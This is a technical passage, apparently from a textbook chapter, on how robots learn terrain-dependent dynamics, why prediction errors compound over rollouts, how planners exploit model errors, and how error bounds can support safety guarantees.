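A vehicle's motion depends on the ground as much as on its motors, and in a new place the ground is usually the largest unknown. A dynamics model trained on firm soil can be badly wrong on ice or sand. The robot can try to recognise the new ground from a distance, or it can drive onto it and learn from what happens, which is riskier.

### How the ground changes the motion

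Friction limits the force that a wheel can exert on the ground. Slip is the share of a wheel's turning that does not become forward motion. If a wheel turns far enough to carry a rover 5 m but the rover advances only 4 m, the slip is 20%. At 100% slip, the wheel spins in place. Sinkage is how deep the wheel sinks into the ground. On a slope, part of the robot's weight pulls it downhill.

A descent lengthens the stopping distance more when friction is low. The rover from the earlier examples, braking from 3 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.6, needs 0.76 m to stop on level ground and 1.10 m on a 10-degree descent. With a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 1.53 m on level ground and 3.77 m on the same descent, and it can't stop on descents steeper than about 17 degrees.

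Raja, Agishev and colleagues (2025), in *ProTerrain*, predict a robot's motion with a physics simulator that includes all of these effects. The simulator treats the robot as a set of points with mass. Where a point at height p has pressed below the surface, at height h, the ground pushes back with the force

k(h − p) − d·w,

where k is the stiffness of the ground, d is its damping and w is the speed at which the point moves out of the ground. The driving force on the point is

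μmg[S(u − v) − ½],

where u is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed and S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A point at rest sinks until the stiffness term equals the weight it carries. If it carries 100 N, it sinks 1 cm when k is 10,000 N/m and 10 cm when k is 1,000 N/m. The driving force is zero when the robot moves at the commanded speed, so a robot that is climbing must always slip a little. The force can't exceed ½μmg, and on a slope that pulls harder than this, the robot slides back whatever speed the controller commands.

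Such simple formulas do not describe loose grains. In *Learning Terrain Dynamics*, Chang, Hubicki and colleagues (2020) simulated a hopping robot with a motor program that should have lifted it 30 mm. On grains, the program lifted it only 7.64 mm because the foot sank and the grains absorbed the energy. They had found earlier that a larger motor amplitude does not always produce a higher jump on grains.

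A model that receives only the robot's state and commands cannot distinguish one kind of ground from another. Suppose the same commands move a vehicle 20 m on some days and 26 m on others. Training then pushes the model towards a prediction of about 23 m, which is wrong on all of those days, with a large noise variance. Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, looked for such cases by grouping recorded drives with similar starting states and commands. In one group, the vehicle went farther on flat ice and on downhill dirt than on flat dirt. They argue that most of this apparent noise is epistemic, because it comes from the model's lack of information about the ground. More data will help, however, only if a sensor distinguishes the cases.

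### Looking ahead and feeling the ground

Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with a laser, can observe the ground ahead of the robot, but only its surface. In tall grass, the lidar measures the height of the grass, while the robot rests on the soil underneath. Raja and colleagues therefore predict two height maps, one for the visible surface and one for the surface that supports the robot. They learn the first from lidar and the second from the recorded paths of robots that drove there.

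Wheel-speed, inertial and joint sensors measure the effects of contact with the ground. If the wheels turn at 3 m/s while the robot advances at 2 m/s, the robot is slipping, whatever the ground looks like. But these readings come too late for the robot to avoid that ground. *Verti-WM* (Pan, Xu and Xiao, 2026) points out that these sensors cannot distinguish between a slope, a rigid obstacle and a soft patch until the robot's motion has changed.

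Which sensors matter most to a learned model depends on the terrain. In *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation*, Roth, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained a model for a four-legged robot and then removed its inputs one at a time. On simulated stairs and ramps, the error in the predicted final position rose from 0.27 m to 0.41 m without the scan of terrain height, but only to 0.28 m without the inertial and joint readings. On flat ground, it rose from 0.14 m to 0.44 m without the height scan and to 1.22 m without the inertial and joint readings.

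Jiang, Liu and Qian (2025), in *Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments Using Proprioceptive Measurements*, cite the entrapment of NASA's Spirit rover on Mars as evidence that vision cannot capture what lies below the surface of soft ground. Opportunity, the other rover of the same mission, had earlier become trapped in a dune called Purgatory. Angelova (2008), in *Visual Prediction of Rover Slip*, uses that incident to introduce an early attempt at warning rovers of slip. The method classifies the terrain ahead from stereo images, estimates its slope, and predicts slip from the slope with a separate learned function for each type of terrain.

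Angelova also used the slip that the rover measured as it drove as training labels, so no one had to label images as sand or gravel. Because different types of ground can produce the same slip, the learning algorithm had to infer the terrain type from appearance and slip together. Tests covered soil, gravel, sand, asphalt and sandy slopes in the Mojave desert, and a prototype Mars rover ran the slip predictor on board. Later researchers used Gaussian processes to relate slip to the shape of the ground, which adds a measure of uncertainty for slopes the rover has not tried.

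Sorting the ground into types helps only if the new ground resembles a type for which the robot already has a dynamics model, as Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments*. Grass with patches of mud, or loose gravel on hard soil, may fit none of these types. The robot then has to use the closest model it has, and in a bad case it drives on ice with a model of pavement.

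### Reading the map along the predicted path

Nye and colleagues avoid fixed types by giving the model a detailed map. Their robot, a full-sized all-terrain vehicle, uses lidar and a camera to map the 100 by 100 m area around it. Each cell of the map is 40 cm wide and contains 36 numbers. Four describe the shape of the ground, and the other 32, from a pretrained image network, describe its appearance.

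Most earlier models compress such a map into a single list of numbers at the start of a prediction and use that list throughout. But a vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 50 m during a five-second prediction, so it ends on ground far from where it started. Nye and colleagues' model reads the map again at every 0.1 s step. It first predicts a provisional next position from the current state, the command and the last five seconds of driving. It then places 40 points on the map where the two wheel tracks would be, uses the numbers there to correct the provisional prediction, and passes those numbers on to the next step. After fifty steps, it has predicted the whole path.

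The model's mean squared position error rose from 1.21 m² to 1.50 m² when it used the cells under the whole body instead of those under the wheel tracks.

The training data was 2.2 hours of snow-free driving at one site in spring, summer and autumn. The test data was 2.1 hours of driving at that site and another, and included steeper hills. About 34% of the test data came from winter, with thick ice and snow 15 to 23 cm deep. The table gives the mean squared position error in m² for all the test data and for three subsets, which are drives on snow, drives with a slope of at least 5.8 degrees, and drives with an average speed of at least 6 m/s.

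| Model | Snow | Slopes | High speed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physics formula for a vehicle | 2.68 | 2.31 | 2.83 | 2.10 |
| Learned, state and commands only | 2.54 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 1.99 |
| Learned, with a camera image | 2.34 | 1.69 | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| Learned, map read once, gaps left | 2.49 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Learned, map read once, gaps filled | 2.10 | 1.97 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Learned, map read at every step, gaps left | 2.45 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
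| Learned, map read at every step, gaps filled | 1.74 | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

Nye and colleagues report the reduction from 1.46 to 1.21 as a 17.1% improvement. These are squared errors, so the improvement in metres is smaller, from about 1.21 m to 1.10 m. It also depends on a second network, which estimates the contents of the many map cells that lidar leaves unmeasured, especially on slopes. Without those estimates, reading the map at every step reduced the error only from 1.73 to 1.70, and the model with a single camera image did better on snow and slopes.

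The best model still struggled on snow, where its squared error was 44% higher than over the whole test set, although lower than any other model's. In one test drive, ice broke under the vehicle's right side, the tyres dropped into the new rut, and the vehicle slowed down. Every model predicted that it would go farther than it did. A map of the surface shows unbroken ice in such a place, and the previous five seconds of driving would have shown the ice holding.

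### Why the average error is a poor guide to safety

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model's average error mainly measures how well it predicts uneventful driving. Suppose one model's predictions are off by 0.5 m on 99 drives and by 10 m on the hundredth, while another's are off by 0.7 m on all 100. The first has the lower average error, about 0.6 m, but the second is much safer near a drop.

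Nye and colleagues use their groups of similar drives to find the difficult cases. Within each group, they measure how far apart each pair of paths is by taking the largest distance from a point on one path to the nearest point on the other. When the paths in a group diverge widely, the ground caused the difference. They sorted the data by this divergence into ten equal parts, and every model had its highest errors in the part with the most divergence. The model given only the state and the one given a camera image did much worse there than the models given maps.

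The method can find a difficult case only if the data contain similar commands on other ground. It misses an unusual manoeuvre that the vehicle tried only once, because there is no group of similar commands to compare it with.

Average and worst results also differed when the models controlled the vehicle. The controller simulated 825 possible action sequences ten times a second and followed a reference line. On a course of 524 m with steep slopes and banked turns, each model drove four trials at a target speed of 8 m/s:

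| Model | Average distance from the line (m) | Largest distance (m) | Human interventions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physics formula | 0.81 | 5.51 | 3.75 |
| State and commands only | 0.45 | 3.35 | 0 |
| With a camera image | 0.65 | 4.90 | 0.75 |
| Map read once | 0.43 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Map read at every step | 0.60 | 2.74 | 0 |

The model that reads the map at every step ranked third by average distance from the line, but its maximum distance was the smallest. It would have been the only model to avoid a drop 3 m from the line. Its advantage was 25.3% over the model that reads the map once and 18% over the much simpler model that has no map.

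The evidence from the vehicle is weaker than the evidence from recorded data. The onboard computer could not run the models with filled-in maps, so the drives used the versions that had shown almost no benefit from rereading the map. On a faster, flatter course, with one trial per model, the state-only model had the lowest maximum deviation, at 2.29 m against 2.62 m. A person had to intervene once when the new model's controller cut a corner and steered toward dense vegetation. Nye and colleagues attribute this to the controller's settings, because the vehicle went where the model had predicted. The tests provide no evidence about stopping distances, since the vehicle had no automatic brakes and the data set excludes braking.

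### Simulated falls, soft soil and uncertain heights

A model trained on data without failures has little basis for predicting them. Roth and colleagues collect failure data in simulation, where 10,000 copies of a legged robot walk, collide and fall in parallel. Their model uses a height scan and recent sensor readings to predict the robot's position over the next five seconds and the probability of a failure. They then train it on recordings of a real robot that a person steered safely through snow and forest and over pavement.

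In simulation, the new model's error in the final position was 41% lower than that of an earlier model that has only a horizontal laser scan, which cannot distinguish a staircase from a wall. A planner reached its goal in 74% of trials on stairs and ramps with the new model and 49% with the earlier one. Training on the real recordings reduced the mean position error by a further 34% in forest, 31% on snow and 30% on pavement, measured on new recordings from similar places.

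For safety, missed failures matter more than position error. On stairs and ramps, the model missed about 13% of the action sequences that ended in failure, as did the earlier model. Among walls and pillars, it missed 13%, while the earlier model missed only 7% because it raised more false alarms. The real recordings cannot correct this because they contain no collisions. Roth and colleagues expect that the model may fail on ice or in deep mud, and they do not expect it to work outside its training conditions.

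Soft soil is hard to simulate with the physics of rigid bodies. Pan and colleagues combine two models to cover it. One is a purely learned network for rigid ground, T, and the other is a model for soft ground, N, which contains formulas for how soil compresses and shears. A small third network, the gate, looks up the local terrain and combines their predictions as

T + α(N − T),

with separate values of α for horizontal motion, vertical motion, tilt and heading. Suppose T predicts an advance of 30 cm and N predicts 20 cm. With α = 0.5 the combined prediction is 25 cm. The gate may choose any α between −1 and 2, so it can also go beyond both models. With α = 1.5 it predicts 15 cm, which is useful if both underestimate the slip.

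Pan and colleagues report that, where the ground changes from one type to another, the combined model's prediction error is 34.6% lower than a learned model's and 21.7% lower than a physics-based model's. Both of those models had trained on only a third of the simulated data. Compared with a network trained on all of it, the combined model's error after 1.6 seconds was 11.4% lower at such changes (0.58 m instead of 0.65 m) and 8% lower on soft ground, but 7% higher on rigid ground.

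They also trained a driving policy using the combined model as a simulator. After 1.4 hours of training, the policy completed 19 of 20 test courses, while a policy trained for 33 hours in a detailed physics simulator completed 18. With a separate model learned from 70 minutes of real driving, a small vehicle completed four of five runs, compared with two of five for a policy transferred from simulation, but five runs are too few to establish a difference. The larger limitation is that the model needs a correct map of heights and ground types to predict how a vehicle moves on soft soil. A robot in an unknown place would still need a way to find out where the soft soil is.

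A map built from sensor data contains errors, and Raja and colleagues study how those errors affect a robot's predicted path. The simplest approach gives each cell of a height map an independent random error, but this makes the ground unrealistically rough. With cells 10 cm wide and a standard deviation of 5 cm, the typical height difference between neighbouring cells is 7 cm, a slope of 35 degrees, and a simulated robot bounces over it. Storing a separate correlation for every pair of cells would solve the problem, but a map of 128 by 128 cells has 134 million pairs. Raja and colleagues instead draw an independent error for each cell, scale it by the predicted uncertainty there, and blur the result so that neighbouring cells share most of their error. Simulating the robot on several maps made this way gives a range of predicted paths.

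On recordings of two tracked robots in mud, undergrowth and tall grass, this reduced the average path error from 0.72 m with independent errors to 0.64 m. A single map without any uncertainty gave 0.66 m, so the main benefit should be a realistic range of paths, but the sampled paths hardly differed from each other. The best of ten was only about 2 mm closer to the true path than the average path was. The average gap between the stated and the observed coverage of the error margins fell only from 0.56 to 0.54, where zero would be perfect. Part of the reason may be that the model treats only the heights as uncertain. It predicts a single value for friction and stiffness at each place, and Raja and colleagues leave epistemic uncertainty to future work. On ice that looks like wet rock, all the sampled paths would be computed with the same wrong friction.

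### Learning the ground by touching it

If the robot cannot recognise the ground in advance, it has to adapt after contact. Ward and colleagues make this fast by doing most of the learning beforehand. They describe the change in the robot's state over one time step as a weighted sum of eight learned functions,

α₁G₁(s, a) + … + α₈G₈(s, a).

The functions are the same on every kind of ground, and only the weights differ. On new ground, the robot computes the weights by least squares from its latest measurements, without retraining any network.

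The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot with eight levels of friction between pavement and ice. Two levels were absent from the training data, one in the middle of the range and one more slippery than all the others. With half a second of measurements, the method predicted the robot's next state better than a network that had trained on the same data but could not adapt. When the robot used the method to steer between trees on the unfamiliar ice, it had no collisions in four trials, compared with 11 when it used the network that could not adapt.

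Even a half-second delay matters near a hazard, because a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 1.5 m on the old weights before it has the new ones. If the measurements come from both sides of a border between two surfaces, the new weights will fit neither surface. The method also needs varied driving. Ward and colleagues warn that the calculation becomes unreliable when the robot drives steadily in a straight line. A robot that crosses ice slowly and without steering therefore learns little about how it will slide in a turn until it makes one.

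Chang and colleagues started with less prior knowledge of the ground and used a real robot, a hopper that moves up and down on a vertical rail. The equations for the robot's own mechanics are known, so the only unknown is the force from the ground. The model starts with the force a solid floor would exert. The robot computes the best motor program for a target height, jumps, and calculates the actual ground force from its recorded motion. A Gaussian process learns the difference between the actual force and that of a solid floor, and the robot computes a new program for the next jump.

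On an aluminium plate, the robot's first jump was within 5% of the target height. On a trampoline, the first jumps fell short by more than 40%, and most of the second ones went too high. On a bed of poppy seeds, the first jumps fell short by 55% to 65%. After three rounds of learning, the robot's jumps on the seeds were within 10% of the target, and after ten rounds they were within 5%, which is about how much identical jumps on the seeds varied. The robot also learned to push twice on the seeds instead of once.

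The robot learned quickly because it had only one force to learn, but its first attempts on the trampoline and the seeds relied on a false assumption. This was harmless on a rail, but a robot that had to leap across a ditch would have fallen in before it had any data about the seeds. The experimenters also loosened the seeds with a blower and let them settle before every jump, but outdoors each jump would change the ground for the next one.

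Jiang and colleagues try to keep the first contact safe as well. In their simulations, a legged robot measures the strength of granular ground with each step, and a Gaussian process turns the measurements into a map with a lower bound ℓ(x) at every point x. They assume that strength changes by at most L per metre. A new point x′ counts as safe if some point x that is already safe satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h,

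where h is the strength the robot needs. Suppose h is 1,000, L is 200 per metre and the lower bound at the robot's position is 1,300. The robot may then step anywhere within 1.5 m. If it measures a lower bound of 1,100 at the edge of that circle, it may go another half metre beyond it. Among the safe points that could enlarge the safe region, it considers those nearest its goal and chooses the one with the greatest uncertainty.

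In two simulated scenarios, the robot went around a weak area and reached its goal after 210 and 461 iterations. This is the only one of the three methods that limits the risk before the robot touches new ground, but it needs many measurements. The safety margin is also smaller than it appears, because Jiang and colleagues state a confidence of 99.7%, while their formula gives an interval of √3 standard deviations on each side of the mean, which corresponds to about 92% for a normal distribution. The simulated robot is a point on a grid that receives a noisy strength value at each location, so the tests do not show whether a real leg can measure strength that well.

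The value of L also has to be estimated or assumed. If the true value in the example is 600 per metre, the lower bound of 1,300 justifies a step of only half a metre, and the robot could walk a metre too far onto ground that the map marks as safe. Strength can drop within a single step at the edge of a hard crust over loose sand, although soil formed by the same processes may well change gradually, as Jiang and colleagues argue.

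## How do small prediction errors grow over many steps?

A dynamics model predicts one time step ahead. To look further, a planner puts the predicted state back into the model with the next planned action, and repeats this as needed. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout. With time steps of 0.1 s, a two-second rollout takes 20 steps, and only the first starts from a measured state. Every later step adds a new error to a prediction that is already slightly wrong.

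### A bound on the error

The largest possible accumulated error depends on two numbers. The first, e, is the largest error the model makes in a single step from any state. The second, L, is the largest factor by which one step of the real dynamics can multiply the difference between two states under the same action. For the falling pole in the earlier example, whose tilt grows by 10% per step, L is 1.1, so two such poles that start one degree apart are 6.7 degrees apart after 20 steps.

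Let E_n be the distance between the predicted and the true state after n steps. In the next step, the dynamics stretch this distance to at most L·E_n, and the model adds an error of at most e:

E_{n+1} ≤ L·E_n + e.

The rollout starts from the true state, so E_0 is zero. The bound is then e after one step, e(1 + L) after two, and after H steps

E_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^{H−1}) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eH if L is 1. For a one-step error of 1 cm, this gives:

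| L | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.09 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 1.2 | 0.26 m | 1.87 m | 73 m |

When L is well above 1, reducing the one-step error extends the planning horizon only slightly. With L = 1.2, halving that error adds fewer than four steps before the bound reaches the same 1.87 m.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random dynamics and lets L be the stretching factor of either the real dynamics or the model, whichever is smaller. An engineer can force a neural network to have a small L, but e must still bound its one-step error in every state, and that error can be large. The model that learned a slope of 0.88 from noisy readings of the pole has an L below 1, but its one-step error is 0.22 times the tilt,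 or 2.2 degrees at a tilt of 10 degrees.

### Why the bound is loose and still matters

The bound assumes that the model makes its largest error at every step, always in the direction that the dynamics stretch most. Real errors partly cancel. If L is 1 and the one-step errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the typical error after 20 steps is 4.5 cm instead of 20 cm.

The stretching can also be temporary. For example, suppose a state has two numbers, x and y, which follow x′ = 0.5x + y and y′ = 0.5y. One step can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.21, so for e = 1 cm the bound after 20 steps is about 2 m. But an error in y affects x for only a few steps before dying out, and the total error never exceeds 5.3 cm.

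The designers cannot use any of this in a proof unless they know it holds. If they know only e and L, they cannot rule out the system x′ = Lx with a model that is off by e in the same direction at every step, which reaches the bound exactly. With L = 1.2 and e = 1 cm, they therefore have to keep the rover 1.87 m from the drop to guarantee safety over a 20-step plan, even if its predictions are usually right to within a few centimetres. To justify a smaller margin, they need to know more about the dynamics, such as that errors in y die out.

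There may be no finite L where a wheel meets a stone or a kerb, because a millimetre's difference in the wheel's position can determine whether it clears the stone or hits it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes long rollouts as brittle in tasks with a lot of contact.

### What drives the growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured which properties of a system and its data make errors grow. They built linear systems with a state of three numbers and set their poles, the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink in the long run. Then they trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs of each system and tested them on other runs.

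The poles had the largest effect on the error. When they were well below 1, the error soon levelled off. As they approached 1, it grew much faster, and above 1 the predictions diverged too quickly to plot. More random noise in the motion raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Enlarging the state from 3 numbers to 81 did not make it grow faster either, provided that the larger system did not amplify differences more. Network depth, layer size and the amount of training data had little effect.

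On simulated robots, the ranking of the models changed from one robot to the next. A model that always predicts zero performed well against the others because its errors do not compound, which shows that slow error growth alone does not make a model useful for control. In the balancing tasks, one-step errors shrank as the controllers brought the robots towards the upright position, where most of the data lay. A model trained on such data is probably least accurate in the states where a fall begins.

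Newer work qualifies the finding that network design hardly matters. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) rolled out models of a simulated running robot and saw an ordinary network's predicted states grow enormous after about ten steps. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a fixed overall size, prevented this. It limits how far the predicted state can move per step, so the state's distance from the start grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, though the prediction can still be wrong. In tests on a quadrotor, *SkyJEPA* (2026) found that errors also accumulate more slowly when the model predicts a latent state instead of the physical one.

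### How planning makes the errors worse

All of these measurements used actions fixed in advance. A planner instead chooses its actions by simulating many candidate plans and picking the one with the best predicted result. This favours plans that the model overrates, a problem researchers call model exploitation. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 10 points in reality, and the model's errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest one, which is typically about 12.5. With 10,000 plans, the highest is about 13.9.

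A safety check on every plan can still let a fatal one through if the check relies on the same model. Suppose the rover considers 100 fast approaches to the drop, over different patches of ground, and every one of them would carry it 5 cm over the edge. The model's error in the stopping position has a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a plan passes if the rover is predicted to stop at least 5 cm short of the edge. A fatal plan then passes only if the model underestimates the stopping distance by at least 10 cm, or two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%. Among 100 plans with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is 90%. If fast approaches earn more reward, the planner will prefer a fatal plan that passes to any slower plan that is safe.

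Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimisers select inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts large returns or complete safety. Younger's planner imposes a safety condition at every step and can certify that a plan meets it in the model, but the real robot may behave differently.

A second cause of exploitation is that a better policy takes the robot to new places. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) found that a model's error was higher on data from a simulated robot's current policy than on data from all the policies the robot had used so far. Training the model for longer did not noticeably reduce its error on the current policy. They improved learning by giving more weight to data from policies similar to the current one, but such data exist only once the robot has tried a similar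 policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a very accurate model is usually exploitable. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but worse in the model. If a slight adjustment to some policy improves its result in the model and worsens it in reality, the policies before and after the adjustment form such a pair. If no slight adjustment to any policy does this, the model and reality must rank all policies identically. Any model that ranks even one pair differently, or treats two unequal policies as equal, is therefore exploitable, except in the trivial case where all policies score the same. This remains true if the robot considers only nearly optimal policies.

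The theorem does not say that the misranking is large, or that an optimiser will find it. For large misrankings the paper derives a safe horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps ahead count γ^t as much as an immediate one, so that the planner in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's and the real probabilities of the next state, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Then the model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each as long as

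1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 10 steps. Planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires δ to be 100 times smaller.

This result is hard to apply to robots because it covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and because total variation ignores distance. If the motion has almost no randomness, a prediction that is off by a millimetre has a δ of 1, just like one that is off by a metre. Asadi and colleagues had pointed out the problem with total variation in 2018 and measured errors by distance instead.

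The size of the effect varies between experiments. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied learned rewards instead of learned dynamics, but the selection works the same way. With learned rewards, searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task, whereas with the correct reward it maintained or improved the return on all but one. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when a simulated two-link pendulum learned to swing up. It suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned after every step, so each new measurement corrected the accumulated error. However, replanning helps only while the robot still has a safe action left.

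### Shorter rollouts

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes MBPO, a widely used method that starts rollouts from real recorded states and runs them for one step at first and up to 25 later in training. Because the starting states come from throughout the recording, the rollouts still cover late stages of the task without the model having to predict all the steps before them.

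A short rollout can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. Suppose the rover is 1.2 m from the edge at 3 m/s, on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3. It needs 1.53 m to stop, so it will fall. But a five-step rollout with full braking covers only 1.13 m, so it ends with the rover still on solid ground.

Many methods therefore add a learned estimate of what happens after the rollout ends. Ni and colleagues show that this estimate can be a larger source of optimism than the model. Longer rollouts make the planner less dependent on it. With γ = 0.99, for example, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.13 after 200.

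### Predicting several steps at once

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that never takes its own predictions as input. It consists of H separate functions, each trained to predict the state after a different number of actions, from one to H, starting from the measured state. Only the policy uses the intermediate predictions, to choose its next action.

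With a one-step model, an error in an early step affects all the later rewards, so it enters the bound on the error in the predicted total reward once for every remaining step. With the multi-step model, each prediction's error enters the bound once. For a rollout of H steps, this reduces the factor on the bound's main term from H(H − 1)/2 to H − 1, or from 28 to 7 when H is eight. In three simulated control tasks with rollouts of up to eight steps, the multi-step model did as well as or better than the one-step model.

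The improvement depends on error growing slowly as each prediction spans more steps. There are far more sequences of eight actions than single actions, so the same recordings cover a much smaller share of them. The theory also applies mainly to dynamics without randomness. Even a perfect model cannot remove the robot's own sensitivity to small errors. If L is 1.2, a 1 cm error in the measured starting position can grow to 38 cm after 20 steps.

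*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports a newer version of the idea, a diffusion model that generates the whole sequence of future states at once. Policies trained with one-step models got worse as the rollouts lengthened from one step to five. The work attributes this decline to compounding errors that the diffusion model avoids.

### Stopping when uncertainty rises

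A fixed rollout length is too long where the model is poor and needlessly short where it is good. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the model's uncertainty to decide when to stop. Rollouts with an ensemble usually pick one member at random for each step, which turns the members' disagreement into extra randomness in the simulated motion. Their method combines the members into a single prediction that keeps only the estimated aleatoric noise, and uses the disagreement to calculate how much information about the real motion is lost at each step. A rollout stops when the loss at one step or the total loss so far is too large. The limit on total loss catches small errors that accumulate in regions similar to the training data.

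*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) reports that a small one-wheeled robot trained with such rollouts raced better than a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving. The method assumes that the model has no systematic error where the ensemble members agree. If the ensemble were trained on the noisy pole readings, its members would agree on the wrong slope, so the rollouts would continue despite the error.

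Ni and colleagues removed the fixed limit on rollout length. They stop a rollout only when the disagreement exceeds its highest value in the recorded data, and their rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps. When they lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of the data, scores fell to almost zero on 16 data sets, because the shorter rollouts relied too heavily on the overoptimistic estimate of later rewards. This contradicts the usual advice to keep rollouts short, at least for methods without a penalty for uncertainty.

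The evidence comes from simulated benchmarks that measure reward. The method was among the best on only 3 of 15 data sets that covered a narrow range of behaviour, which is the kind of data a cautious robot tends to collect. Ni and colleagues also chose some settings for each data set by testing the finished policies in the true simulator, and a robot that must not fail cannot run such tests.

Stopping a rollout early also leaves the rest of the plan unchecked. A planner comparing rewards can use an estimate for that part, but an estimate does not show that the robot will survive. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore count leaving the trusted region as a failure when they use their rollouts for safety. Similarly, the rover could accept only plans that bring it to a standstill before the rollout ends.

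## How can an uncertain model support a safety guarantee?

A robot with an inaccurate dynamics model can still be safe if it has a correct limit on the model's error. Suppose the rover's designers know that the friction coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.8. They cannot predict exactly where the rover will stop from 3 m/s, but it will need at most 1.15 m, the stopping distance at a friction of 0.4. If the rover always starts braking with at least that much room, it will not go over the edge for any friction in that range.

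### The proof in five steps

Most safety proofs for robots that learn their dynamics extend this argument:

1. The designers assume that the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth, and that they know how smooth.
2. From this assumption and the data, the robot calculates error bars around its predictions that contain the true dynamics with high probability. The set of plausible models consists of all the functions that stay within the error bars.
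3. The robot carries out only plans that are safe under every plausible model and that end in the safe set, where its backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely.
4. It records what happens.
5. It recalculates the error bars, which are now narrower, and returns to step 3.

With full braking as the backup controller, the safe set contains every state from which the rover could stop in time at the lowest plausible friction. Suppose the rover is 1.5 m from the edge and moving at 3 m/s. It can safely drive on for one time step of 0.1 s, because it will then have 1.2 m left. A second step would leave only 0.9 m, too little to guarantee that it could stop. If the rover had braked for one step farther from the edge and lost 0.59 ± 0.05 m/s, however, the friction would have to be between 0.55 and 0.65. The longest plausible stopping distance would then fall to 0.83 m, so the second step would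 also be safe.

Step 3 is pessimistic planning, in which the robot plans for the worst plausible model. For the rover, that is always the model with the lowest friction. A tall robot that tips over when it brakes too hard would also have to check high frictions. With more complicated dynamics, the worst model can be different for every plan.

Because each plan must end in the safe set, the guarantee extends beyond the end of the plan. After each action, the robot looks for a new plan that passes the test. If it finds none, it completes the old plan, which takes it to the safe set, where the backup controller takes over.

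The proof uses probability only in step 2. If the error bars contain the true dynamics, the robot never fails, however long it runs. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this guarantee with methods that limit only the probability of failure at each time step. Under those methods, the total risk can keep growing as the robot runs.

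### How wide the error bars must be

For a Gaussian process, a theorem gives the width. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction for each coordinate of the next state is off by at most βσ(x), for every input x and at all times, where

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ))).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ(x) is the Gaussian process's standard deviation at x, which consists of a state and an action.
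- B is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, which measures how large and how steep the function is relative to the kernel.
- R is the noise level. Large measurement errors must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- γ is the most information that the robot could have gained about the function from as many measurements as it has made.
- d is the number of coordinates in the state, and δ is the permitted probability that the error bars miss the true dynamics anywhere. Dividing δ by d shares this probability among the coordinates.

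The designers have to supply B, because no finite amount of data can rule out a sharp spike between two measurements. With a squared exponential kernel and a prior variance of 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over three length scales has a norm of at least 1.4. The norm is at least 2.3 if the same fall happens over one length scale, and at least 20 if it happens over a tenth of one. An abrupt change, such as the border between rock and gravel, therefore requires a large B.

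The information γ is the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/R²), where K is the table of kernel values for the measured inputs. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, one measurement provides 0.35 units of information. A hundred measurements at the same place provide 2.3 units, because most of them add little to the earlier ones, while a hundred at unrelated places provide 35. Within a limited region, most new measurements have earlier ones nearby, so for common kernels γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements.

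With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 10, d = 2 and δ = 0.01, β is 7.7. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises β only to 8.5, but doubling B raises it to 9.7. Error bars of 7.7 standard deviations are wide. A norm of 2 already limits the function to values between −2 and 2, so the error bars add little until the standard deviation falls to about 0.26. At a noise level of 1, that takes 14 measurements at the same place.

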